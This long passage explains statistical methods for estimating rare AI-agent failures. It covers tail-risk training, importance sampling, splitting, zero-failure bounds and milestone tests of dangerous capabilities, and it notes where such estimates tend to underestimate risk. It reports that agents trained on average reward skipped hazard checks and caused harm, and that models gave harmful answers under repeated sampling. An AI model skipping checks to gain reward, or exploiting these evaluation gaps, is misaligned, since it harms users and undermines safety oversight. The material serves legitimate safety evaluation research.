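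Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied language-model agents on 1,295 harmless business requests. In an average of 12.4% of runs, a hidden hazard made it dangerous to carry out the request directly. The agent could check first, but checking slightly reduced its reward. The researchers compared GRPO, a common training method that maximises average reward, with one that gives bad runs more weight. Their method, TAP, uses the entropic risk of the reward r instead of CVaR:

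(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)], with β = −2

The weight of a run grows exponentially as its reward falls. For the model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Harm when the hazard was present | Tasks completed when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 99.0% |

Training on average reward taught the agent to skip the few checks it had been making. TAP reversed this with only a small drop in completed tasks, but the agent would still do harm in roughly 8% of all runs. For another model, OLMo-3-7B, TAP reduced harm only from 84.8% to 81.6%.

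Multiplying the penalties by four or eight did not fix GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so a very large penalty has hardly more effect than a large one. TAP rescales rewards in the same way, so it trains an agent to avoid the worst run in a group but penalizes a disaster almost as heavily as one ten times as bad. The researchers also made the hazards appear in 40% of training runs and corrected for this in the calculation. They could do this because they had planted the hazards themselves.

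### When a tail average fails

CVaR at 5% averages only the worst five runs out of a hundred. If the erratic agent has 100 test runs, there is a 37% chance that none fails and the estimated CVaR is 0. There is also a 37% chance of one failure, which gives the correct figure of 20, and a 26% chance of an estimate of 40 or more. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that CVaR estimates become unreliable when violations are rare. Simulations that make failures artificially common can help, but only with failures that the simulation can produce.

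Shapiro and Li prove a related result: an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough loss can change CVaR by any amount. Suppose the erratic agent also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units, or €1 billion. Its CVaR doubles from 20 to 40, while its VaR stays at 0. Ten thousand test runs would almost certainly not include this loss. CVaR may therefore depend mainly on an event nobody has observed, though some authors reasonably regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since a risk measure should respond to a possible disaster.

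For some loss distributions, the tail average is infinite. Suppose the chance of losing more than x is x^(−a) for every x above 1. If a is greater than 1, CVaR is VaR multiplied by a/(a − 1), so it is twice VaR when a = 2 and 11 times VaR when a = 1.1. If a is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite. Any set of records still has a finite average, so the analyst gets a plausible number, but it tends to grow as more records come in.

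Real losses may have an upper limit, such as the value of the company, but some have no agreed price. Majumdar and Pavone assume all costs are measured in money. The analyst has to choose a monetary value for deaths or a permanent loss of control over an AI system, and that choice may determine the result. Averaging is also less appropriate for irreversible losses, because a bankrupt company cannot make up the loss on later runs.

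### A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe

One response is to define a catastrophe as a loss above ℓ and require P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε. Nobody then has to put a number on how bad a catastrophe would be, the limit makes sense even if the average loss is infinite, and a developer cannot offset a higher risk of disaster with better everyday performance. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) favours such a limit for robots and self-driving cars because proving them safe in every situation is impractical. It cites aviation's threshold of one in a billion per flight hour as a precedent.

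The main objection is that the limit does not account for how far a loss exceeds ℓ. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for losses that vary widely in size. Setting several limits would help, for example one in a thousand for losses above €100,000 and one in a million for those above €10 million. A fixed limit also does not account for benefits, so it would rule out a medical agent with a risk just above ε but allow an agent with a trivial use and a risk just below it.

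The limit is also equivalent to requiring that VaR at level ε be no more than ℓ, so it has the same weakness when risks are added together. Suppose a regulator allows a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per run. An agent that makes 3,000 independent runs a day could meet that limit and still have a 67% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within a year. A limit on the whole deployment over a stated period would prevent this, but the developer would then have to show that the risk per run is far lower. Keeping the annual chance below 1% would require a risk per run of about one in 110 million.

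## Estimating rare failures by simulation

A limit such as one catastrophe in 110 million runs is useful only if somebody can estimate a probability that small. The obvious way is to run the agent N times in a test environment and divide the number of failures by N, which statisticians call plain Monte Carlo sampling. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

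√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, observing that many would take about 100 million runs. At ten minutes per run, this is about 1,900 years of agent time.

A rough estimate takes fewer runs. With three million runs, the estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value.

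### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

One observed failure proves that an agent can fail, but it is poor evidence of how often. Many testers only search for failures, a method engineers call falsification. A persistent search will nearly always find one if the simulator allows unlikely enough events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so engineers learn little from it about the system they are testing.

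Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the likeliest path to a failure. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise, wind and the behaviour of other vehicles. It treats the search as a Markov decision process in which it chooses the disturbances, and its reward for a run that ends in failure is:

ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂) + … + ln P(x_T)

Here P(xₜ) is the probability that the disturbance at step t would occur in ordinary operation. A run without a failure gets a reward of minus infinity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest reward is the most probable one that ends in failure. The program learns by trial and error, more often retrying opening sequences of disturbances that have earned high rewards. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, because it controls the disturbances by choosing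 the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators.

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor to find encounters in which only the new system failed. An AI developer could make the same comparison before replacing one version of an agent with another. Other researchers soon applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars.

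The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure. Suppose the most likely path has a probability of one in 100 million, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in a billion. The total is then about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the probability of the most likely path. A search that finds no failures also cannot prove that the system has none.

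### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total. The tester alters the system so that failures are common, runs the altered system, and gives each run a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original system produces trajectory x, and q(x) the probability that the altered system does. Let f(x) be 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is:

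μ = Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The expression on the right is an average over runs of the altered system, in which each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The tester runs the altered system N times, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. This estimate is correct on average, as long as the altered system can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose an agent destroys a client's folder only if it picks the wrong folder (a chance of one in 1,000) and then dismisses a warning (also one in 1,000). The altered agent makes each mistake half the time, so about a quarter of its runs destroy the folder. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. The estimate is about a quarter of that, or one in a million, which matches the true probability.

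Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of such an estimate into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail, and D measures how much the weights of the failing runs vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the example, all the failing runs have the same weight, so D is zero and 300 runs give an error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same error.

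The ideal altered system would always fail and would produce each kind of failure in the same proportion as the original. A single run would give the exact answer, but building such a system requires knowing μ, so testers approximate it. In the cross-entropy method, they run a rough first version, see which failures have the largest weights, and adjust the system to produce more of those. Engineers used importance sampling to test aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars in the 2010s.

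### Why long runs are difficult

The folder example works so well because the alteration affects only the two steps that matter. In general, the weight is a product over every step of the run:

w = [p(a₁)/q(a₁)] × [p(a₂)/q(a₂)] × … × [p(a_L)/q(a_L)]

Each probability is conditional on everything that happened earlier in the run. Suppose the alteration has a side effect, and at every other step it raises the chance of some harmless choice from 1% to 2%. Each of those steps multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.01. The average squared weight then grows by about 0.5% per step, and the number of runs needed for a 10% error grows with it:

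| Other steps in the run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 100 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 65,000 |
| 5,000 | 45 trillion |

Beyond about 2,400 steps, plain sampling takes less computation. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes counts as a step, so an agent can pass 2,400 steps in fewer than 2,000 words.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because the variance depends heavily on enormous weights that hardly ever occur. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the variance is infinite although the method still works. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a usable estimate generally takes about e^K runs, where K is the average of this quantity over the original system's failures:

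ln[p(x)/(μq(x))]

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With 5,000 other steps, e^K is about 24 million, far below 45 trillion. But the same formula gives one million for plain sampling, so importance sampling still needs more samples, and the number it needs still grows exponentially with length.

### Splitting a failure into stages

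Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unaltered, so it needs no weights. It divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common:

P(failure) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

The probability of a rare failure is the product of the chances of reaching each stage on the way to it, given that the run has reached the stage before. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the previous one.

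López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe the procedure for wireless networks. The tester starts M runs and follows each until it either reaches the first stage or ends. The share that reach the stage is the estimate of p₁. The simulator saves the exact state of each successful run at that moment. The tester then draws M starting points from the saved states, using some of them several times, and continues each with fresh randomness towards the next stage. The squared relative error of the final product is roughly:

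(1 − p₁)/(p₁M) + (1 − p₂)/(p₂M) + … + (1 − p_K)/(p_KM)

For six stages with a probability of one tenth each, this is 54/M. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 5,400 partial runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. Two stages with a probability of one in a thousand each would take about 400,000 in total. The number needed in practice is higher, because runs that continue from the same saved state share a past, so they are not independent.

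Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a closely related method, subset simulation, in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail. It uses the same product of probabilities, but it creates new samples by making small random changes to those that have already reached a stage. It usually sets each threshold so that the top tenth of the samples pass.

Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state. For an agent, that state includes the conversation, the files and every outside system the agent has interacted with. A tester can restore a copy of a company's file server, but can't reset a live website or make a person forget an email.

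The method also needs a score for how close a run is to failure. If an agent must get past several safeguards before it can do damage, the number it has passed is a reasonable score. But if the agent can also wipe the drive with a single unexpected command, a run can go straight from the start to failure. Such runs are as rare in the first stage as in plain sampling, so the tester will probably never see one.

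### Tests on language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They did not try to bypass the models' safety training. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

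The researchers then applied importance sampling, using altered versions of the models that gave harmful answers more often. To limit the weights, they blended the altered model's probabilities with the original's. They could also switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, so that later tokens no longer affected the weight. The estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of answers needed more for flattery, which was rarer.

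This comparison is weak evidence about harmful answers much rarer than one in 10,000. Even at one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 plain samples contain no harmful answer, and the researchers left out requests for which they found none. They still list estimates as low as five in a trillion. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so forecasts for deployment have to cover many inputs.

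Another method extrapolates from mixtures of the original model and a less safe variant. For each token, a mixture takes a weighted average of the scores that the two models convert into probabilities. The tester measures the failure rate for several mixtures in which failures are common, then extends the trend to the original model alone. Suppose the rate is 10% when the original has a weight of 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each increase of 0.1, it will be one in a million for the original alone.

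Researchers took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and used this method to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat a simpler form of importance sampling than the one Angell and colleagues used. The test shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated probabilities are accurate. The steady trend is only an observed pattern and may not continue beyond the last measured mixture. If the logarithm of the rate fell 20% faster from there, the true probability in the example would be a quarter of the estimate.

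*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts subset simulation to cases where nobody can write down a score for closeness to failure. Its scores depend on how near a sample lies to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. The method was first tested on distorted images of handwritten digits, which a classifier got wrong 0.40% of the time. Conventional subset simulation estimated this rate at 0.96%, while the five best SCARCE scores all gave estimates of about 0.40%. However, a failure rate of 0.40% is high enough to measure by plain sampling.

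The researchers then estimated how often users would get Llama 3.1 8B to give a harmful answer, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%. Attackers succeeded in 5–25% of cases, and the failures were rare only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, such as one in 1,000. For a different style of attack, recalibrating the method on labelled examples reduced the error from about 42% to 2.9%.

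SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits only overestimates, although safety testers have more reason to worry about underestimates. Under the guarantee's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true value.

Yang and colleagues, at Columbia Business School, tested the rarest events. They trained the altered model to raise a guide score, such as the average log-probability of a chosen word, and penalised it for departing from the original. Angell and colleagues' method requires examples of the failure to build the altered models, but this one requires only a suitable guide score. They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion).

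In most of these events, a chosen token appeared somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Testers can calculate such probabilities accurately even when they are as low as one in a billion, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step whether or not it appears. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, where the aim was for estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. The last column also counts the training of the altered model.

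| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Reduction in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token text | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order, 10-token text | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token text | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common tokens in any order, 10-token text | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | None (about 150 times the cost) |

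For single tokens with probabilities below one in ten million, the average reduction was more than 800-fold. The gains were generally smaller for Gemma 2 than for GPT-2. They were also smaller for events that could happen in many different orders. A destructive act by an agent is more like these events, since the agent may reach it by many different sequences of commands.

No one has yet tested any of the four methods on an agent that uses tools over a long run. Angell and colleagues used single questions and models that do not reason before answering. Current agents may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, and in importance sampling each of those tokens affects the sample's weight.

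### Missed ways of failing

An estimate from an altered system can be badly wrong and still look reliable. Suppose the agent in the folder example can also destroy the folder by overwriting it, and does so in two runs in a million. The true probability of losing the folder is then three in a million. The altered agent deletes the folder in a quarter of its runs and overwrites it in one in 100 million. An overwriting run would have a weight of 200, but 300 runs have only a three-in-a-million chance of including one. The tester will almost certainly report one in a million, a third of the true figure.

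The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size of the failing runs:

(Σw)²/Σw²

If all the weights are equal, this diagnostic equals the number of failures. If one weight dominates, it is close to 1, and the tester can see that the estimate rests on a single run. In the example, about 75 runs end in deletion, all with the same weight, so the diagnostic takes its highest possible value, about 75, even though the estimate misses two-thirds of the risk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic cannot show whether the altered model covers failures that nobody has observed. Chatterjee and Diaconis object to judging an estimate by its observed variance, which is also misleadingly low in this example.

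Testers can also average the weights of all the runs, including those without a failure. The expected average is 1, so a much lower figure means that the altered system leaves out much of what the original does. But the missing overwriting runs would lower the average by only two millionths.

A better check is to build a second altered system differently and compare the estimates. If one system fails mostly by deletion and the other by overwriting, the tester at least learns that both routes exist. Testers can also plant a failure of known probability and see whether the method estimates that probability correctly, though success with one failure does not prove that the method covers every route to another. Extrapolating from a less safe variant can also miss routes, because the trend mainly reflects that variant's most common failures.

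A partial safeguard is to take some of the runs from the original system. If half come from the original, no weight can exceed 2, because the combined probability of any trajectory is at least half its original probability. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a cap W to derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with confidence 1 − β:

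Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the observed variance of the weighted results. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, this limit approached the true failure probability faster than the limit from plain sampling. The failures in this simulation lay in a region of starting conditions that a program could learn to map.

The guarantee requires many runs when failures are very rare. With 95% confidence and a cap of 2 on the weights, the last term alone is about 17/(N − 1), so bringing the limit down to one in a million takes at least 17 million runs. Plain sampling can reach the same limit with about three million runs if none of them fails. The guarantee has to cover routes to failure that nobody has thought of, and only the runs from the original system can be relied on to reveal those. Blending the two models at every token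 would make the limit much looser, because with an equal blend each token can double the weight, which raises the cap to 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens.

### Errors in the simulator

All these methods estimate the probability of failure in the simulator, which may differ from the probability in the real world. He et al. warn that the gap can make robots and self-driving cars look safer than they are. Real-world tests avoid the problem, but they are slow and expensive and can injure people.

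Importance weights correct for changes to the agent but not for mistakes in its simulated surroundings. To extend their method to conversations, Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user. Given the same conversation so far, this user is equally likely to give a particular reply whether it is talking to the original model or the altered one. The probabilities of the user's replies therefore cancel out of the weights, so the weights don't correct the estimate for any unrealistic behaviour by the simulated user.

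More runs do not reduce errors that come from the simulator itself. If a failure requires two independent conditions, and each is five times too rare in the simulator, the estimate will be 25 times too low, even if its sampling error is only 10%. Small errors also multiply in splitting. If the estimated probability of each of six stages is 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of the true probability.

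Splitting makes some of these errors easier to find, because the early stages are common enough to count in real use. Suppose a failure has six stages, and the simulator gives a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before. A company with a million logged runs should then find about 100 that reached the fourth stage. If it finds 500, the simulator underestimates the chance of reaching at least one of the first four stages. Even if the simulator is right about the last two stages, the company should expect the final estimate to be about five times too low. The logs contain too few cases to check those two stages.

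## What a record of tests without failures can show

Three million runs without a failure are enough to put an upper limit of one in a million on an agent's failure rate, including failures of kinds that nobody has thought of. The tester doesn't need an altered model, weights or a score for closeness to failure. However, the runs have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will do in service.

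### The rule of three

If each run independently fails with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred runs without a failure give a limit of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one run fails, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n, and if two fail, it rises to 6.3/n, so a long record with a single failure can still show that the failure rate is low.

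The 95% describes the method, not the particular agent. An agent that fails at a rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record, but a clean record does not mean the agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a developer tests twenty versions of an agent and each fails at a rate of 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one version gets a clean record, and the developer may well release that one.

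A good agent can also fail during testing. If its true failure rate is 1/n, it has only a 37% chance of completing n runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit the test is meant to demonstrate. For very low limits, even a perfect agent would take too long to test. In the earlier example, an agent making 3,000 runs a day needed a risk of one in 110 million per run to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below 1%. Demonstrating that would take 330 million clean runs, or about 6,300 years of agent time at ten minutes per run.

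### Driving without a fatality

The best-known application of this calculation is to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of three gives the same figure if each mile is a trial, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

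Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Ten years later, one fleet has almost reached the 275 million miles: Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in five US metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's crash rate is 7.8 divided by the distance, or 0.03 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

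The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it does not show how many people died. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. With one death, it would take 435 million miles to get the limit down to 1.09. The national death rate is also a poor standard for this fleet, because it includes rural roads and freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

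A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also has far fewer fatal ones, but the size of the reduction varies widely between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human figure, while its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller overall advantage than Waymo's figure for serious crashes. The fleet had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

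### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard than cars. For the threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours that He and colleagues cite, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take about 340 years to accumulate that many hours.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can validate software to such a level by testing it. The conclusion also holds for Bayesians, who start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose every failure rate seems equally plausible at first. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the software will run for another s hours without one is:

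t/(t + s)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand without one. To be 99% sure of the next thousand, the tester needs a record of 99,000 hours without a failure.

An assessor who starts out more confident will get better figures, but the confidence comes almost entirely from the initial belief, not the tests. Software that fails once in a million hours has a 99% chance of passing a 10,000-hour test, and software that fails once in a billion hours is almost certain to pass it, so passing shifts the odds between the two by only 1%.

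Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, partly addresses this problem. Few assessors can defend a complete initial belief, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. But an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence, based on how the developer built the system, that it fails in at most one run in a million. The method uses whichever initial belief consistent with this statement leads to the weakest conclusion.

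Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, all of the confidence sits exactly at ε and all of the doubt sits just above b. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is then:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With θ at 90%, ε at one in a million and b at one in 100,000, reaching 95% confidence takes about 83,000 clean runs, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. (Only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the claim is true.) If the initial confidence is only 50%, the number rises to 327,000, which is more than the rule of three requires, so a weak initial belief saves no testing. No number of clean runs can raise confidence that the true rate is no higher than ε above the initial 90%, because the true rate might exceed ε by too little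 for the tests to detect.

Initial confidence in a system reduces the testing needed, but not enough to make a rate of one failure in a billion hours demonstrable. Even an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is ten times lower would need 830 million hours without a failure. That initial confidence is also hard to justify for an AI agent, because nobody designed its model part by part.

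### Testing a dangerous task in stages

For some tasks, the rare event is a success. A developer may want to show that an agent is unable to set up its own servers or acquire money without help. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for this purpose. They divided a task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and counted how often it reached the next. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product:

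P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_{k−1})

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, the product of the four rates is one in 10,000. Testers would need an average of 10,000 complete runs to see one success, but only ten runs to see one at any single milestone. Splitting also multiplies the rates for each stage, but it starts each stage from states that the system reached by itself, whereas a person usually prepares the starting states in the milestone method.

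Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared these estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using two older OpenAI models. They ran each task 100 times from start to end and 100 times from each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent had also passed every milestone in order, the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they graded only the final answer, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and the estimates were consistently too low.

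The estimates were too low because the milestone method counts only one route to the right answer, and agents sometimes took another. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, so the error is likely to be larger for work such as repairing a big program, where there are many sensible places to start. For a dangerous task, this error makes the agent look safer than it is.

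Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks in which the agent could not pass a milestone alone. At each step, an expert looked through several possible continuations, from most to least probable under the model, and picked the first useful one. If this was number i on the list, the method multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is at most one half, even if almost any continuation would work, so an agent that was nearly certain to complete ten easy steps would get an estimate of about one in a thousand. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the method's estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the actual success rates.

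### From single attempts to a campaign

An agent that fails once may try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what milestone tests with no successes can show about a campaign of B attempts, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. They find that the answer depends mostly on what progress a failed attempt erases.

A full reset sends the agent back to the beginning after any failure, as when a company discovers an intruder and closes every account that the intruder has opened. To complete the task, the agent then has to pass all k milestones in a row. Such a sequence can begin at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign, so the chance of completion is at most:

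(B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…p_k

If the agent keeps all its progress, as when it still has the money or passwords that it obtained earlier, a failure costs it only the attempt. Its k successes can then fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the limit is:

[B!/(k!(B − k)!)] × p₁p₂…p_k

For a long campaign, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the limit under a full reset, but multiplies the limit by about 16 with four milestones and retained progress.

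The paper's example is a task with four milestones used by Phuong and colleagues. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If an agent passes each milestone with probability p, it fails all forty attempts with probability (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives an upper bound on p of 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. If the probabilities differ between milestones but fit the record equally well, their product is smaller, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

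Suppose the developer will accept a 1% risk that the agent completes the task. Under a full reset, B − 3 can be as high as 166, so the record supports a campaign of 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports only ten attempts. The middle row of the table applies the paper's general formula to a case between these two.

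| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts with a completion risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The difference is even clearer if the number of attempts stays at 169. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time has a completion risk of about 1% if failures erase its progress, and more than 99.9% if it keeps its progress. A developer who reports forty failed attempts therefore tells readers very little about the risk without also stating how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

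The developer also needs far more tests when the agent keeps its progress between attempts. To limit the completion risk to one in 10,000 over a campaign of a million attempts, the developer needs about 1,200 failed tests under a full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Where there are checkpoints, the developer should concentrate on the longest stretches between them. Testing the short stretches adds little to the guarantee because a persistent agent will almost certainly get through them eventually.

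### Prepared states and hidden causes

These limits depend on an assumption that the tests do not check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It is that at every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. This could easily be false. An agent that has set up a server itself knows how the server is configured, whereas an agent given a server that a tester prepared has to find out. An agent may also learn from its failed attempts. The model further assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by a different route, and this assumption failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

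It is not enough for the assumption to hold on average. The paper shows this with a task that has two milestones, retained progress and two attempts. A hidden factor, fixed at the start of each campaign, determines whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The factor might be whether the company under attack has reused one password on all its machines. Suppose 1% of companies have. A tester who sets up a new company for each test will find a 1% success rate at each milestone and multiply the two rates to get a completion risk of one in 10,000. The actual risk is one in 100, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

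The error is larger with four milestones. If a hidden factor of this kind fully determined success, an agent with an average success rate of 8.8% at each milestone would complete the task in 8.8% of campaigns, about 1,500 times the rate obtained by multiplying the four success rates. The forty failed tests would then be no stronger evidence than forty failed attempts at the whole task.

Testers could look for a hidden factor by letting an agent that passes one milestone continue to the next in the same environment. If it then succeeds much more often than an agent starting from a prepared state, some common factor affects success at both milestones. But this check requires some successes, which a clean record doesn't have. The developer then has to rule out common causes by other means, such as varying the passwords, software and network layout between tests and recording which of them matter.

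### Certificates for repeated outputs and conversations

In a campaign with a single milestone, the only unknown is how many attempts the agent needs. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study the same question for unsafe outputs in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. For each prompt, their method predicts a number of outputs such that the model will probably produce at least that many before its first unsafe one. The method is a form of survival analysis, because many prompts produce no unsafe output before the tester stops.

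They first train a program to make these predictions. They then take a separate set of prompts, decide in advance how many outputs to generate for each, and adjust the predictions until an estimated 10% of prompts fail earlier than predicted. To save computing, they skip some prompts at random and give more weight to the similar ones that remain. This guarantees that about 90% of new prompts will last at least as long as predicted. The guarantee is looser if a few prompts carry a lot of weight. According to the paper's formula, with 20,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed share falls from 90% to about 87% if all the weights are equal and to about 72% if some are as high as ten.

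Unlike the rule of three, the guarantee holds even if a model's successive outputs depend on one another. In a test with a small Llama model and about 30 million outputs, close to 90% of prompts went as long as predicted without an unsafe output, although a toxicity classifier, not a person, labelled the outputs. However, the guarantee applies only if new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the 90% is an average over all prompts. If one prompt in ten comes from an attacker, the guarantee could hold even if the prediction is wrong for every one of those prompts.

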